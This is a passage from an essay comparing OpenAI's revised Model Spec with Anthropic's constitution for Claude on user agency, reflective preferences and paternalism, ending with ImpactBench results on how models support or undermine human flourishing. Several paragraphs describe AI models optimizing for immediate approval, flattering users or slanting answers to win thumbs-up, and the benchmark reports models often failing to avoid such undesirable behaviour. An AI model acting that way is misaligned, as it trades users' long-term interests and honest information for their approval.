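In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. The company says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values, as well as their instructions. The new version has five main values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises one of them, human agency, as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

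In a passage from its revised Model Spec, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI warns that a model which "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people in the cases they didn't anticipate. It also warns against the opposite mistake of privately deciding what someone really wants. GPT should consider how a user might respond to more information or more time to think. If someone is about to send an angry email, GPT can mention that he may regret it, but it shouldn't treat that prediction as a decision he has already made.

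This gives the reflective reaction a modest role. GPT may use its prediction of what the user would think later as a reason to raise a point with him now, but the user as he is today makes the choice. This works well for an email with one author, but it would be harder to apply to the dam, where residents disagree and the system can't let each of them decide.

OpenAI also lets users ask for an answer from a particular perspective, but GPT shouldn't assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). If a user has mentioned being a committed Democrat and later asks about a Supreme Court decision, GPT should give the same balanced account that anyone else would get, even though a slanted answer might well earn more thumbs-up.

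Anthropic takes a similar position in *Claude's constitution*, its description of the values it wants Claude to have. It doesn't want Claude to serve people's short-term impulses at the expense of their long-term interests, or to flatter them so that they come back. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friendship is good for them. Relying on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who wants a piece of code may be happy never to learn how to write it, but someone who has said she wants to improve her programming should get a different kind of help. Anthropic also warns Claude against being paternalistic.

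Anthropic gives more weight than OpenAI to what is good for the user, while OpenAI gives more weight to the user's own decision. The two approaches would often lead to the same reply. Both companies appeal to what people would think on reflection, and neither uses measured feelings as the standard.

People's present wishes can also conflict with their earlier ones. Suppose a user tells GPT not to let her order sweets on impulse, and a week later asks it to order a lava cake. Under OpenAI's rules, as Mowshowitz describes them, GPT should first check whether she means to override her earlier instruction, and order the cake if she says she does. Mowshowitz thinks people should be able to make such instructions harder to override. That would help the user if she was thinking clearly a week ago, but it would get in her way if she now has a good reason to make an exception, such as her birthday.

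He also regrets that OpenAI removed passages asking its model to be kind and to love humanity. OpenAI described much of what it cut as guidance on style, but he doesn't think loving humanity is a matter of style. The company had already said in its *Model Spec* (2025) that it would keep updating the document in response to feedback and what it learned from serving users. This process resembles Aliman and Kester's feedback loop, except that a company does the rewriting, not a society.

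Both documents describe aims. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Anthropic says much the same about Claude. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, provides some evidence of how models actually behave. They tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations, using 809 measures of whether a model's behaviour supports or undermines people's flourishing. A language model scored the conversations, and in 83.3 percent of the cases that human experts reviewed, most of the experts agreed with it.

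The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7 percent of tests but avoided the undesirable behaviour in only 53.1 percent. Emotional support was a common strength. The models were weakest at helping people learn and develop skills, where they showed the desirable behaviour in 45.9 percent of tests and avoided the undesirable behaviour in 16.3 percent. The conversations were simulated, so they can't show what happens to real people over months of use. But the pattern is what one would expect if it is easier to make someone feel better during a conversation than to leave her more capable after it. A student who receives a finished essay may be delighted and give it a thumbs-up even though she has learned nothing.
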